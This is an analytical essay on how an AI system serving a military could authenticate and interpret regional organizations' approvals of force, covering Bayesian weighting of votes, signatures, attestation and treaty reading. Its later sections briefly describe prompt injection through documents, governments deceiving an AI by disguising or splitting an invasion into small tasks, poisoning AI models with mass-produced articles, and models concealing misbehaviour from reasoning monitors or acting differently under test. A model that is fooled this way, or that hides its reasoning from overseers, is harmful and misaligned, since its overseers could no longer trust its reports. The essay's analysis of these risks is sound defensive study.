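An evidence rule could have separated the rescue from the occupation in Santo Domingo, and might have done the same in Grenada. It would have supported guarding Kazakhstan's airports while allowing an AI system to refuse requests connected with shooting protesters. On Iraq, the lack of NATO support and of clear Security Council authorization were reasons to refuse. But the American and British governments would have supplied much of the evidence about Iraqi weapons, and their main claims turned out to be false. The system would have needed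 to give more weight to the UN's nuclear inspectors, who reported two weeks before the invasion that they had found no sign of a revived nuclear weapons programme.

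## How much a regional vote adds to legitimacy

A government that wins a regional vote for a war usually claims that the vote makes the war legitimate. That claim could mean that a body with the legal power to permit force has done so, though a regional organization rarely has that power on its own. It could mean that other governments and the public accept the war. Or it could mean that the vote is evidence that the war is justified.

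A war can have Security Council authorization without majority public support, or the reverse. *Social Cues* (Jonathan Chu, 2025) lists American polls from past interventions. In 1994, only 34% of Americans supported intervening in Haiti, although the Council had authorized force there. In 1999, 53% supported the Kosovo campaign, which the Council had not authorized.

### Why approval might tell outsiders something

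Powerful states often seek approval for wars they could fight alone. By the end of November 1990, the Security Council had passed twelve resolutions on Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, the last of which authorized force. The United States supplied most of the troops and equipment, and its partners were a military burden. In *Coercion Through IOs*, Alexander Thompson asks why the United States worked through the Council anyway.

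He draws on research on committees in the US Congress. Legislators can't study every bill, so they rely on committees, but they learn much more from a committee's support if its members disagree with one another and are not more extreme than the legislature as a whole. By the same reasoning, outsiders learn little when a "coalition of the willing" supports a war, since its members joined because they already agreed.

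Thompson thinks approval informs both foreign leaders and foreign publics. Leaders want to know how far the intervening state means to go. A state that seeks approval from a diverse body accepts delay, scrutiny and limits on its plans, which a more ambitious aggressor would be less willing to do. Foreign publics know less about the crisis, so they rely on the vote to judge the intervention. In a Canadian poll from January 2003, two-thirds said they would believe the UN over the Bush administration if the two disagreed about Iraq's weapons.

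Other political scientists explain the effect differently. Terrence Chapman focuses on the member hardest to persuade, because its agreement is the most surprising. Voeten (2005), in *The Political Origins of the UN Security Council's Ability to Legitimize*, treats the Council as a bargain among great powers. On his account, its approval reassures other states that a war will not bring those powers into conflict. In all three explanations, approval is informative only if the voters could plausibly have refused.

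Thompson concludes that regional organizations confer less legitimacy than the Security Council, because their members are more alike and have narrower interests. That is a reasonable starting point, but members can still disagree sharply, as in 2023, when two ECOWAS members threatened to fight any force that ECOWAS sent to Niger. Thompson also notes that parties with similar preferences can send each other more informative signals. Senegal's government might therefore learn more from an ECOWAS vote than Japan's would.

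An organization's past refusals are an imperfect guide to whether its members can refuse. A state that wants approval has to present defensible aims, so it may drop its most aggressive plans before it asks. An organization that has approved every request could be servile or so strict that governments bring it only strong cases.

### What survey experiments have found

*Let's Get a Second Opinion* (Grieco, Gelpi and colleagues, 2011) describes a survey experiment on how endorsements affect American support for a hypothetical military operation. Randomly chosen groups received different versions of the same story, and the researchers compared their answers. According to Chu, joint approval by NATO and the Security Council raised support by about 24 to 27 percentage points in the national telephone survey. The two organizations always agreed, so the experiment can't show which one mattered.

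Chu separated them. His respondents read about a humanitarian crisis in which the US government wanted to intervene, and he varied which organizations approved:

- **United States, 1,000 people.** NATO's approval alone raised support by 26 points compared with a story in which both organizations opposed intervention. Adding the Security Council's approval raised it by another 4 points, which could have been chance.
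- **United States, 408 people.** This survey also included a version in which only the Security Council approved. On average, NATO's approval was worth about 16 points and the Council's 6.
- **Japan, 7,852 people in two surveys.** NATO's approval alone raised support for an American intervention by about 16 points and the Security Council's alone by about 7.
- **Egypt, 1,839 people.** The Arab League's approval raised support for an American intervention by almost 6 points. Neither NATO nor the Security Council had a statistically significant effect.

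He also polled 103 British members of parliament, though not as an experiment. When he asked which single approval would make them more likely to support a humanitarian intervention, 47% chose NATO's and 21% the Security Council's.

These results fit poorly with the theory that an organization's approval persuades people by giving them information. If people valued approval from a diverse body that is hard to persuade, the Security Council should have swayed them more than NATO. The Japanese respondents saw the Council as the more diverse and demanding of the two, but those who saw an organization this way were not significantly more swayed by its approval. Chu also told some Americans how many lives an intervention would save and how much it would cost. The effect of NATO's approval stayed at around 26 points, although the theory implies that people who have such facts should rely less on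 NATO's opinion.

Chu argues that people follow organizations that represent a group they identify with. In a separate American survey of 598 people, support was about 16 points higher when the United States, Canada and several European countries were in favor than when they were opposed. When the same countries acted through NATO, the difference was about 33 points. The Egyptian result fits Chu's explanation too, but it also fits the idea that people learn most from those who share their outlook. None of these experiments tests Thompson's claim about foreign leaders or covers the African Union or ECOWAS.

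The surveys provide very little evidence about lawfulness. Fewer than a quarter of the 1,000 Americans in Chu's first survey correctly picked the Security Council as the only listed body that could authorize force. In another of his surveys, telling some respondents that the intervention needed the Council's authorization to be legal reduced support when NATO also opposed the intervention, but made little difference when NATO approved.

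He also discusses a Japanese experiment by Tago and Ikeda (2015), in which an American operation was about equally popular whether the Security Council approved it unanimously, the Council approved it over some objections, or Russia and China vetoed approval. It was less popular when the United States had not asked for approval. The public may reward a government for asking, but it would be a serious mistake for an AI system to treat a failed request as approval.

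Public support is also least reliable as a sign of lawfulness when a war begins, which is when an AI system would need such a sign. Sarah Maxey, writing in *Daedalus* about the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, describes short-term increases in public support and deference to the president at the start of each. A system that relied on public support would have been most likely to help in those early weeks.

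The designer of an AI system needs to know which approvals *should* change the system's estimate of whether a war is justified. Surveys show only which approvals change people's minds, so the theory is still useful here even if most people don't reason that way.

### Putting numbers on an approval

Bayes' rule shows how much an approval should count as evidence. In its odds form:

**odds after approval = odds before × (chance of approval if justified ÷ chance of approval if aggressive)**

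Suppose an AI system starts with even odds that an operation is justified rather than aggressive. A regional organization then votes to approve it. If that organization approves 80% of justified operations and 20% of aggressive ones, a yes vote is four times as likely when the operation is justified. The odds that it is justified therefore rise to 4 to 1, or 80% confidence.

If the approval instead comes from a compliant bloc that approves 95% of justified operations and 85% of aggressive ones, the odds rise only to about 1.12 to 1, or 53% confidence. The bloc approves more justified operations than the first organization does, but its approval is nearly worthless as evidence because the bloc also approves most aggressive ones. These percentages are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for any real organization.

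A refusal from the compliant bloc would be much more informative. The bloc refuses 5% of justified operations and 15% of aggressive ones, so a refusal lowers confidence from 50% to 25%, close to the 20% that follows a refusal from the first organization. This favours the condition rule, under which a refusal is enough to block an operation, although the bloc would stop only 15% of aggressive operations.

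The result also depends on the system's initial confidence. If that is 20%, approval from the first organization raises it to 50%, while approval from the compliant bloc raises it to about 22%. The government requesting help therefore has an interest in persuading the system to start with a higher figure.

A designer might also want to combine approvals. Independent approvals from two organizations with the first one's record would raise even odds to 16 to 1, or 94% confidence. But if one organization simply follows the other, its approval adds nothing. The Security Council's 2011 vote on Libya was partly a response to the Arab League's request, so a system that treated the two approvals as independent would have been overconfident.

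The hardest part would be estimating the percentages, because someone would have to decide which past operations were justified, and people still disagree about Kosovo. If the first organization actually approved 40% of aggressive operations instead of 20%, its approval would raise confidence only to 67%. A careful system would use a range of estimates and report how much its answer depended on them.

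### How a few dependent members change a vote

A small model shows how quickly captured votes can make approval less informative. An organization has eleven members and decides by simple majority, so six votes are enough. One member wants approval for an aggression. If all eleven judged independently and each had a 30% chance of voting yes, the proposal would pass about 8% of the time. (This is generous to the organization, because it assumes that even the attacker votes like a neutral member.)

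More realistically, the attacker always votes for its own war, and three members that depend on it always do the same. It now needs only two of the other seven. The chance of getting at least two is 100% minus the chance of getting none or exactly one:

1 − 0.7⁷ − (7 × 0.3 × 0.7⁶) ≈ 0.67

The proposal now passes about 67% of the time, although the other seven members are no more willing to support aggression than before.

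If the organization excludes all four interested members and requires four votes from the remaining seven, the chance of approval falls to about 13%. That is still higher than 8%, because getting four votes by chance from seven members is more likely than getting six from eleven.

The value of the approval also depends on how members vote on justified operations. The table assumes that each independent member supports those 70% of the time, while the attacker and its dependents still always vote yes. The last column assumes even odds, before the vote, that the operation is justified.

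| Voting arrangement | Approves aggression | Approves justified operation | Confidence after approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven independent members, six votes needed | 8% | 92% | 92% |
| Four always vote yes, six votes needed | 67% | Over 99% | 60% |
| Only the attacker excluded, six of ten needed | 35% | 97% | 73% |
| All four excluded, four of seven needed | 13% | 87% | 87% |

Excluding only the attacker from the vote removes more than half of the added risk. It is also the easiest exclusion to apply, because everyone knows which state wants to send troops. Deciding which states depend on the attacker is much harder. A government could receive aid from a powerful neighbour and still vote against it, and excluding every state with such ties might leave few voters.

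A higher threshold can have the same effect without anyone identifying the dependent members. If the organization keeps all eleven members but requires a two-thirds majority, an operation needs eight votes. An attacker already certain of four votes needs four of the other seven, exactly as if the four dependent members had been excluded. But if all eleven members were independent, the two-thirds rule would block about 43% of justified operations.

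### Which assumptions matter most

Most of the difference between 8% and 67% comes from the assumption that four members always vote yes. In practice, dependent governments might abstain, miss the meeting, or vote yes only after the powerful state has changed its plans. If they sometimes refused, their approval would be worth more than the table suggests.

The model also assumes that the other seven members decide independently, but governments may rely on the same intelligence, face the same lobbying or wait to see how an influential neighbour votes. If all seven trusted the same false satellite images, their approval would be little better than one government's. In the extreme case, all seven always vote together, with a 30% chance of yes, and the aggression passes 30% of the time whether or not the four interested members are excluded.

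The comparison between arrangements depends less on the 30% figure. If each member had only a 10% chance of supporting the aggression, approval would be almost impossible with eleven independent members. If four of the eleven were certain to vote for it, the chance of approval would rise to about 15%. Excluding those four from the vote would lower it to about 0.3%.

### The cost of blocking a justified operation

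In this model, excluding the four interested members cuts the chance of approving an aggression by about 54 percentage points, but it also raises the chance of blocking a justified operation by about 12 points, from almost zero to 13%. If both kinds of request are equally common, exclusion is worth it unless blocking a justified operation is more than about four and a half times as bad as approving an aggression. If 90% of requests are justified, exclusion is worth it only if approving an aggression is at least twice as bad as blocking a justified operation.

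By the same comparison, if assisting an aggression is four times as bad as blocking a justified operation, an AI system should be at least 80% confident that an operation is justified before it helps. In the table, approval from the organization with four captured votes leaves confidence well below that threshold, while approval from the seven remaining members meets it.

A genocide could reverse the balance. Someone who thinks that abandoning the victims is four times as bad as wrongly assisting an attack would let the system help at 20% confidence. If the odds were even before the vote, the system would not need approval. Supporters of the African Union's power to intervene and defenders of the condition rule may therefore disagree less about how reliable a regional vote is than about which mistake is worse.

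## How an AI system could check that a regional decision is genuine

An approval counts as evidence only if the organization gave it, and many regional decisions would be easy to fake. The ECOWAS statement that announced troops for Benin on 7 December 2025 is a one-page PDF with an address, a number, a place and a date. It reports that the Chair ordered the deployment after consultation among presidents, but it doesn't include a signatory, the hour, a list of the presidents who took part, a vote or an expiry date. Sierra Leone's State House has a copy on its website, and the country's president, Julius Maada Bio, was the Chair who gave the order.

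### What regional organizations publish

The African Union uses a similar format. A communiqué that its Peace and Security Council adopted in April 2026 has a reference number, a date and a contact address, all of which a forger could copy.

Genuine documents can also mislead about how a body decided. The African Union's *Press Statement of the 1316th Meeting of the PSC* (2025) describes a meeting on Benin "held on 7 December 2025". But according to Amani Africa's *December Monthly Digest 2025* (2025), the PSC's members handled the matter by email, without a physical or virtual meeting. The PSC may count an email exchange as a meeting, but an AI system that looked for minutes would probably find none.

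Official texts often come late as well. Amani Africa's *August Monthly Digest 2025* (2025) gives an average wait of ten days for the PSC's documents, and its *October Monthly Digest 2025* (2025) gives about eight. The PSC released its statement on Benin the same day, so it can move faster in an emergency.

UN Security Council decisions are easier to check. The Council adopts resolutions in open meetings and records the votes (United Nations, 2025), so a reader can compare the resolution with the voting record. NATO decides by consensus and has no vote to record. A digital signature is a code that shows who issued a file and whether anyone has changed it. It is unclear whether the UN, the African Union, NATO or the Arab League attaches digital signatures to its decisions on force, so a designer could not count on finding one.

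The European Union signs or seals the electronic edition of the gazette that contains its legal acts, and publishes the certificates readers need to check it, according to EUR-Lex's *Publication of the Official Journal*. Anyone can upload a file to *CheckLex*, from the Publications Office of the EU, to find out whether it is authentic and unchanged. If the EU has to remove information from an issue, it publishes a new version with a notice and keeps the original in its archives.

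Forgers have already imitated regional organizations:

- In April 2020 Lithuania's defence minister received a fake email from NATO's Secretary General announcing that NATO was withdrawing its troops from the country, according to DW's *Fake 'NATO' email informs Lithuania of troop pullout* (2020). The Lithuanian Ministry of National Defence found that similar messages had gone to the media and to NATO headquarters.
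- In October 2020 ECOWAS disowned a statement on Guinea's election that someone had circulated in the name of its Commission's president. ECOWAS's *Disclaimer concerning a false statement on Guinea* (2020) directed readers to the Commission's website for genuine statements.
- During the Niger crisis, ECOWAS denied that its chair, Bola Tinubu, had proposed a transition plan, as reported by Obiowo (2023), in *ECOWAS denies claim of transition proposal in Niger*.

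### A checking procedure

An AI system tied to a regional organization could work through five steps before helping with a use of force:

1. **Identify the competent body.** The system finds out who made the decision and whether the treaty gives them that power. For a forced intervention by the African Union, that means the Assembly, unless it has delegated the power.
2. **Check the signature.** The system compares it with a key that the organization handed over in advance.
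3. **Confirm the time and version.** The system needs the current text and the dates on which the decision starts and expires.
4. **Check for withdrawal.** The system asks the organization for a fresh, signed confirmation that the decision still stands.
5. **Help, pause or refuse.** The system helps only if every earlier step succeeds.

The ECOWAS statement on Benin would probably have failed the first step. Under the 1999 protocol, the Mediation and Security Council decides whether to send troops, but the statement attributes the order to the Chair and mentions only consultation among the council's members. A digital signature would not have solved this. It would have proved that the ECOWAS Commission issued the statement, but not that the presidents had voted. (What "consultation" meant is a question of interpretation.)

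Ordinary software should handle the second, third and fourth steps and pass only the result to the AI model, because an attacker can fool a language model by hiding instructions in a document. *Treaty-Following AI* lists such attacks among the threats to AI agents, along with fake identities and certificates.

### How a digital signature works

The signer has two linked keys, a private one that it keeps secret and a public one that it publishes. Software first reduces the document to a fingerprint, a number that changes if anyone alters even a comma. The signer uses the private key to turn the fingerprint into a signature, and anyone can use the public key to check that the signature matches the document.

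Suppose ECOWAS publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps the number 7 secret. To sign a decision whose fingerprint is 5, it raises 5 to the power of 7, which gives 78,125, and divides by 33. The remainder, 14, is the signature. To check it, an AI system cubes 14, which gives 2,744, and divides by 33. The remainder is 5, which matches the fingerprint, so the signature is good. If someone had altered the decision and its fingerprint were now 6, the check would fail. Anyone could work out the secret number from such small public ones, so real keys of this type usually have more than 600 digits.

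The system also has to check whose key it is using. iText's *PDF and digital signatures*, a guide from a software company, explains that a certificate doesn't prove the signer's identity if the signer issued it, so a trusted third party has to confirm who owns the key. A regional organization could instead hand its public key to each member in person when the system is built.

Visible marks are much weaker evidence of authenticity than digital signatures. The US Government Publishing Office (GPO) adds a seal to the PDFs it signs, and the seal also appears on printed copies. A forger could copy the printed seal, so an AI system that examined only a scan could accept a fake.

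### Requiring several capitals to sign

With a single key, one thief or one careless official could approve a war. A threshold signature reduces this risk by dividing the key among several holders and requiring a set number of them to take part in signing.

A straight line can be used to split a secret key among three capitals. Suppose the key is 20, the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis of a graph. The line rises by 4 with each step to the right, so its height is 24 after one step, 28 after two and 32 after three. Each capital receives one of these points. Any two capitals can draw the line and find the 20, but a single point fits countless lines and reveals nothing about the key. Real schemes use more complicated curves and let the capitals sign together without ever assembling the key in one place.

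A fixed threshold of signatures fits some voting rules badly. In the nine-member ECOWAS Mediation and Security Council, four votes are enough when only six presidents attend. But a threshold of four would also accept a proposal that five of the nine had opposed, while a threshold of six would reject some valid decisions. NATO's silence procedure is even harder to fit because allies consent by sending nothing, so NATO would have to ask all its members to sign.

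Many threshold signatures also hide which members signed, so a system that disregards the votes of states with troops in the operation would need a separate signature from each member government.

### Keeping a public log

A signature on a decision stays valid even after the organization reverses that decision, so the system also needs a record of later decisions. The organization could keep this record in a public append-only log, which it can add to but cannot secretly rewrite, because each entry includes the fingerprint of the one before it.

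Suppose entry 41 approves a deployment, and entry 42 corrects the list of contributing states and includes a fingerprint of entry 41. If someone later changes entry 41 to allow air strikes, its fingerprint will no longer match the one in entry 42, so anyone who kept a copy of entry 42 can detect the change. Web browsers use public logs built on the same principle to help expose fraudulent website certificates.

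A log with independent timestamps would also show when an approval became official. For Benin, it could have shown whether ECOWAS formally approved the deployment before or after the Nigerian air strikes.

Someone who controls the system's internet connection could still show it an old copy that stops at entry 42. The organization would therefore have to sign regular statements giving the time and the number of the latest entry.

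### When the deploying state controls the machine

These methods work well against outside forgers but less well against the deploying state, which owns the computers, runs the network, sets the clock and chooses what information the system receives. The state may also be able to replace the keys or the model.

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes a "certified referent text", a treaty that the parties agree on in advance. A treaty may stay the same for years, so inspectors would have time to check the copy inside the system. But a regional decision arrives during a crisis, through a network run by the government that wants to use force.

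A government that controls the network can block messages but cannot forge signatures, so the main danger is that it will hide the withdrawal of an approval. To prevent this, the system can send the organization a random number and wait for a signed reply that contains the same number, the time and the latest log entry. Replaying an old reply would fail because it would contain the wrong number. If the government cuts the connection, no reply arrives and the system pauses. The system can also take the time from the reply, which makes it harder to use an expired approval by turning back the computer's clock.

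None of this helps if the government can delete the checks or replace the organization's public key with its own, which would let it sign its own approvals. *Treaty-Following AI* acknowledges that states would need a way to verify that each other's agents "in fact are—and remain—deployed" with the agreed inputs.

Hardware attestation could provide part of that verification. The manufacturer puts a private key inside a chip. When the computer starts, the chip records the software's fingerprints and signs the list with that key. An outside inspector compares the list with the approved version, and a replaced key or model would show up as a different fingerprint.

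But attestation covers only the machine being checked. The government could run an unlocked model on another machine. It could also give an approved system false information, for example by describing an invasion as a training exercise or dividing it into small jobs such as fuel deliveries and bridge repairs. Researchers with physical access to commercial security chips have repeatedly extracted secrets from them, and a state has more time and money than most researchers. The inspector also has to trust the chip's manufacturer, which may be under pressure from its own government. Armed forces may not want to reveal how many such machines they have or where they keep them.

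### Keeping a key outside the country

A stronger design is to encrypt the model and have the regional organization or a group of states hold the decryption key. They release the key for a limited time, such as 24 hours, after the machine has passed attestation and the organization has approved the operation. The state then can't use the model for that task unless they release the key.

Controls on nuclear weapons provide a partial precedent. Under the American two-person rule, nobody may handle a nuclear weapon or launch a missile alone. From the early 1960s the United States also fitted coded locks (permissive action links) to its nuclear weapons in Europe, many of which it had stationed with allied forces. But one government holds the codes and commands the officers. These controls protect that government against rogue officers, thieves and allies, and would not stop a president from ordering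 an illegal attack.

The Thor missiles that the United States stationed in Britain until 1963 are a closer match. A British crew and an American officer each held a key, so neither government could launch a missile alone. This worked because Britain could not easily replace the American warheads. A government that copies a decrypted AI model can keep using it without the key.

Operators may also weaken a lock they think will slow them down. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, claimed in 2004 that the US Air Force had for years set the unlock codes of its Minuteman missiles to zeros. The Air Force has denied it.

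Neither attestation nor outside custody can stop a government determined to cheat from using a different AI system. They are more useful to a state that wants its neighbours to believe its promise. If that state's machines stopped answering attestation requests while its troops gathered at a border, the neighbours would have a warning they would otherwise lack.

### What to do when a check fails

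A missing reply is different from a false signature, and a planned operation is different from one already under way:

| What happened | Planned operation abroad | Operation already under way |
|---|---|---|
| No reply from the organization | Pause and try another channel | Continue under the last verified decision until it expires |
| Signature does not match | Refuse and report the failed check | Ignore the document and ask for confirmation |
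| Genuine withdrawal | Refuse | Help only to protect troops and bring them home |
| Signs that someone changed the keys or model | Refuse until outside inspectors have checked the machine | Switch to human planning |

The system should always refuse openly. If it secretly produced bad plans instead, soldiers could die relying on them, and commanders would stop trusting it.

Outages will happen. EUR-Lex's *Legally binding printed editions* lists three dates, in 2013, 2014 and 2019, when an IT failure made the paper edition of the EU's gazette the binding one. During an outage, a regional organization could likewise have an ambassador deliver a decision on paper or a memory stick. The decision should carry the same digital signature as one sent online, because an attacker would otherwise cause an outage to use the weaker channel.

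The organization could put only the fingerprint of a classified decision in the public log and release the text years later. An AI system on a secure network could check the full text against the fingerprint immediately. The organization would have to add random characters to the text before making the fingerprint, or an outsider could guess likely wordings and test each one. But the public could not tell what the organization had approved until long after the war. A better rule would require a short public approval that names the target state, the type of operation and the expiry date, and would keep only the military plan secret.

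### The risk of blocking lawful defence

An enemy could exploit these checks to stop a state from defending itself or an ally. The simplest method would be to forge a withdrawal, as in the email to Lithuania. The system should therefore respond to an unsigned withdrawal by asking for confirmation, not by stopping work.

An enemy could also cut off the capitals that have to sign. Suppose nine capitals hold keys, six have to sign, and each has an 80% chance of responding within an hour. The chance of getting six signatures in time is about 91%. If a cyberattack disconnects three of the capitals, all six of the others must respond, and the chance falls to about 26%. Lowering the threshold to four would raise it back to about 90%, but a forger would then need only four stolen keys.

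The safest answer is to exempt defence of the state's own territory from the lock. A government could abuse this exemption by staging an attack on itself, as Germany did at a radio station in Gleiwitz in 1939 before it invaded Poland. But if the exemption covers only operations inside the state's borders, the government gains little from a fake attack, because it still can't use the system to plan an invasion. The drawback is that a state that really is under attack may need to hit missile launchers across the border. A designer could allow such strikes for a day or two if several outside governments signed a confirmation that the attack was real.

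When one state helps another, the host government's signature could be enough to start with. If Benin's foreign ministry had held a signing key, a Nigerian system could have authenticated the ministry's request for air support within seconds. But if the mutineers had captured the ministry, they might have been able to use the key.

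## How an AI system could interpret a regional decision

A valid signature proves that ECOWAS issued a statement, but it doesn't show what the statement permits. Diplomats often leave that vague, because governments find a vague text easier to agree on. After authenticating a decision, an AI system still has to work out whether the decision covers the operation a government wants to plan.

### Eight questions

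For each of these questions, the system should quote the words that support its answer:

1. Did this body have the power to make the decision?
2. Did it follow its own procedure?
3. Does the text authorize force, or only support an operation politically?
4. Against whom?
5. Where?
6. By which forces?
7. For what aim?
8. Until when?

If the text doesn't settle a question, the system should answer "unclear" instead of guessing. Some gaps matter less because a designer could fill them with a default, such as having every decision without an end date expire after 30 days, but no default can supply a missing authorization.

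### How lawyers read treaties and resolutions

The first two questions depend on the organization's treaties, and the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out how to read them. Under Article 31, a reader starts in good faith from the ordinary meaning of the words, in their context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. The reader also considers later agreements between the parties, their practice in applying the treaty, and other international law that binds them. A term has a special meaning if the parties intended one. Under Article 32, the reader may use drafting records to confirm a reading, or to settle the meaning when the text remains ambiguous or leads to an absurd result.

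The 1999 ECOWAS protocol provides for a two-thirds vote on sending troops. In ordinary language, consulting people is different from asking them to vote. If ECOWAS had sent troops after informal consultations for years and no member had objected, that practice might support a looser reading of the protocol, but one deployment to Benin would not be enough.

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) treats the method of interpretation as a choice for the designer, who could favour the text or its purpose. The Vienna rules require attention to both, but a system that gave too much weight to purpose might decide that ECOWAS's aim of stopping coups excused a missing vote. That interpretation would suit an intervening government.

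Security Council resolutions are not treaties, so the International Court of Justice reads them a little differently. In its 1971 opinion on Namibia, the court considered a resolution's wording, the discussions that led to it, the Charter provisions it invoked and any other relevant circumstances. In its 2010 opinion on Kosovo's declaration of independence, the court accepted the Vienna rules as guidance but added that a reader may also need to examine Council members' statements at the vote, other resolutions on the same issue, and later practice. The same approach would suit regional decisions, but regional organizations rarely publish their debates, so an AI system would often have little besides the text.

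### "All necessary measures" and translations

The phrase "all necessary measures" usually signals permission to use force, but it doesn't give that permission by itself. In Resolution 2249 (2015), the UN Security Council called on states to take "all necessary measures" against Islamic State, in compliance with international law. The resolution didn't invoke Chapter VII of the UN Charter or use the word "authorizes", and many lawyers concluded that it gave no new permission to use force. An AI system that finds the phrase in a regional decision should therefore check whether the decision authorizes measures or only calls for them, what its legal basis is, and whether the organization has the power to authorize force.

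Language versions can also differ. Under Article 33 of the Vienna Convention, all authentic versions of a treaty normally have equal authority, and readers presume that they mean the same thing. If ordinary interpretation does not resolve a difference, readers adopt the meaning that best reconciles the versions, given the treaty's purpose.

A small difference between language versions can matter a lot, as it does in Resolution 242 on the 1967 Arab-Israeli war. The English text calls for Israel's withdrawal from "territories occupied", while the French "des territoires occupés" can mean all of them. Governments have argued over the difference ever since. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that AI agents reading different versions might reach different conclusions, but that comparing versions could also help them clarify a term. A cautious system would read every official version and answer "unclear"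 if they disagreed on any of the eight questions.

### Two governments, one seat

Counting votes or checking consent requires knowing who speaks for a state. In March 2013 the Arab League gave Syria's seat at its Doha summit to the opposition, and the summit affirmed members' right to arm the rebels, but Bashar al-Assad's government kept Syria's seat at the UN. An AI system checking whether Syria consented to foreign military help for the rebels would have reached opposite answers depending on whether it relied on Syria's representative at the League or at the UN.

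At the UN, the General Assembly decides who represents a state, on the advice of a Credentials Committee. In 1950 the Assembly recommended judging rival claims by the Charter's purposes and the circumstances of each case, so there is no fixed test. The committee often postpones the question, as it did for Afghanistan and Myanmar in December 2021, and envoys appointed by the overthrown governments kept their seats. Postponement is weak evidence that other states still accepted those governments' authority to invite foreign troops.

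When a member's seat is disputed, an AI system should record separately who holds the seat, whether they hold it because the organization decided the dispute or because it postponed a decision, and who controls the country. It should also count the regional vote with and without that member. The 1965 OAS resolution on the Dominican Republic would have failed without the disputed vote, which came from a delegate who represented one side in a civil war.

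### Reading Resolution 2337 and the Benin statement

The table applies the eight questions to the Security Council's 2017 resolution on The Gambia and the ECOWAS statement on Benin of 7 December 2025:

| Question | Resolution 2337 | Benin statement |
|---|---|---|
| Power to decide? | Yes | Unclear: the Chair gave the order |
| Procedure followed? | Yes, fifteen votes to none | Unclear: "consultation" |
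| Authorizes force? | No | Orders a deployment, but unclear whether troops may attack |
| Against whom? | Nobody | Unclear |
| Where? | The Gambia | Benin |
| Which forces? | None named | Troops from four named states; unclear whether this includes aircraft |
| Aim? | Respect for the election result | Constitutional order and territorial integrity |
| Until when? | No end date | No end date |

Resolution 2337, as reproduced in the UN Security Council press release, has thirteen numbered paragraphs. The Council urges, endorses, welcomes, requests and emphasizes, but it "decides" only once, in the last paragraph, to keep the matter on its agenda. In paragraph 9 it asks "all stakeholders, within and outside the Gambia" to exercise restraint, which in its ordinary meaning includes the neighbours who had troops at the border. In paragraph 8 it stresses the importance of the safety of Adama Barrow,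 the election's winner, and notes an ECOWAS decision about it. That paragraph might support sending bodyguards to protect him, but it is a weak basis for military intervention.

In paragraph 7, the Council asks Yahya Jammeh, the defeated president, to hand over power by 19 January, the day of the vote. If Jammeh misses this deadline, that does not automatically permit anyone to attack. Several members also said at the vote that the resolution did not endorse force, and under the court's method those statements count in interpreting it.

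Even a careful reading leaves it unclear what the Council wanted to happen if mediation failed. Paragraph 6 supports ECOWAS in enforcing the result "by political means first" but specifies no second step. Barrow is "President-elect" in paragraph 1 and "President" in paragraph 2, most likely because the first describes the election result and the second the office he had just assumed. The system should therefore have reported that the resolution did not authorize force but was strong evidence that Barrow could invite troops.

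The Benin statement is more ambiguous. ECOWAS reports "consultation among members" of its Mediation and Security Council, which could mean a vote by telephone, general agreement without a vote, or a few calls from the Chair. Only a vote would clearly satisfy the protocol. The statement relies on "relevant ECOWAS instruments, in particular Article 25(e)", so the Chair's power might come from another, unnamed instrument.

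The decision doesn't identify an opponent either. Preserving "constitutional order" suggests the mutineers, but protecting "territorial integrity" could also mean fighting jihadist groups or a foreign army. The force consists of "troops" from four countries, which may or may not include the Nigerian jets that struck the mutineers. Its task is to "support" Benin's government and army, which could mean anything from guarding a ministry to storming a base.

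A system that required ECOWAS approval as well as Benin's request should have asked ECOWAS who had voted and whether the order covered air strikes.

### How a treaty-following agent would do it

*Treaty-Following AI* suggests that agents could write out this kind of reading before they act. Suppose a treaty bars strikes abroad without a valid ECOWAS vote, and Nigeria's air force asks an agent to plan the attack in Benin:

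1. The agent recognizes that the strikes may need regional approval.
2. It finds the relevant treaty provision and lists plausible meanings of "consultation".
3. Because the text is unclear, it consults other law or earlier rulings and ranks those meanings.
4. It estimates the chance of a breach, say 40%, and compares this with the limit in the treaty, say 10%.
5. It refuses and suggests a lawful alternative, such as asking ECOWAS for confirmation.

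Doing this thoroughly at every step would use a lot of computing power. The article suggests that agents could reserve full analysis for doubtful cases, reuse stored reasoning from similar cases, or consult a specialized legal agent.

The treaty could have the agent apply the Vienna rules or stricter ones. States may agree on special meanings, so a regional treaty could provide that only a decision containing the word "authorizes" permits force. That would prevent many arguments about whether a decision that "welcomes" or "supports" an operation also permits it.

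The parties could also stress-test the agents on sample cases until every government accepted the answers. The tests would prove only that the agents reached acceptable results on those cases, not that they used the correct legal method. States accept a similar limit with human judges, whose reasoning they cannot observe directly.

Because Article 31 relies on later practice, a government planning an intervention could manipulate an AI system's interpretation by flooding the internet with claims that neighbours had always treated a phrase as permission for force. In 2025 researchers found that a pro-Russian network called Pravda was producing up to 10,000 articles a day, probably to influence AI models. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated false narratives at least 33% of the time. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests limiting agents to authenticated records of state practice.

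The article also expects states to want agents that choose defensible readings favouring the state, as government lawyers often do. Parties to a trade agreement might tolerate the resulting small differences in interpretation. But an agent meant to restrain its own government from going to war should adopt the reading a neutral judge would choose, because governments can make a defensible legal argument for almost every intervention.

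### The stated reasoning may not be the real reasoning

An agent's written reasoning can be well argued and still have little to do with how it reached its answer. *Treaty-Following AI* discusses experiments by the international lawyers Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis, who asked language models about customary international law. The models correctly described the method for identifying a customary rule and gave plausible answers. When the researchers pressed them on how they had reached those answers, they found that the models had searched the general literature, including reports by non-profit groups, instead of following the method and looking for evidence of what states do and what they believe the law requires.

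Training can make this worse. Models trained on human approval tend to favour answers their users want, and an air force wants to hear that its operation is legal. In other experiments, researchers penalized models for including thoughts of misbehaviour in their written reasoning, and the models learned to leave them out. Stress tests help only partly, because some models behave differently when they detect a test.

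Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, go further and call the treaty-reading loop "merely advanced prompt engineering". They argue that a model predicts text and doesn't weigh legal risk as a judge does, so ordinary software should control which tools it can use. They are right that ordinary software should control final access, because a persuasive paragraph should not be able to unlock the tools. But ordinary software can't decide whether "troops" includes fighter jets. The model could answer the eight questions, while separate software kept the planning tools locked until the answers met fixed conditions and an outside lawyer had resolved any "unclear" ones.

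### What tests of language models have found

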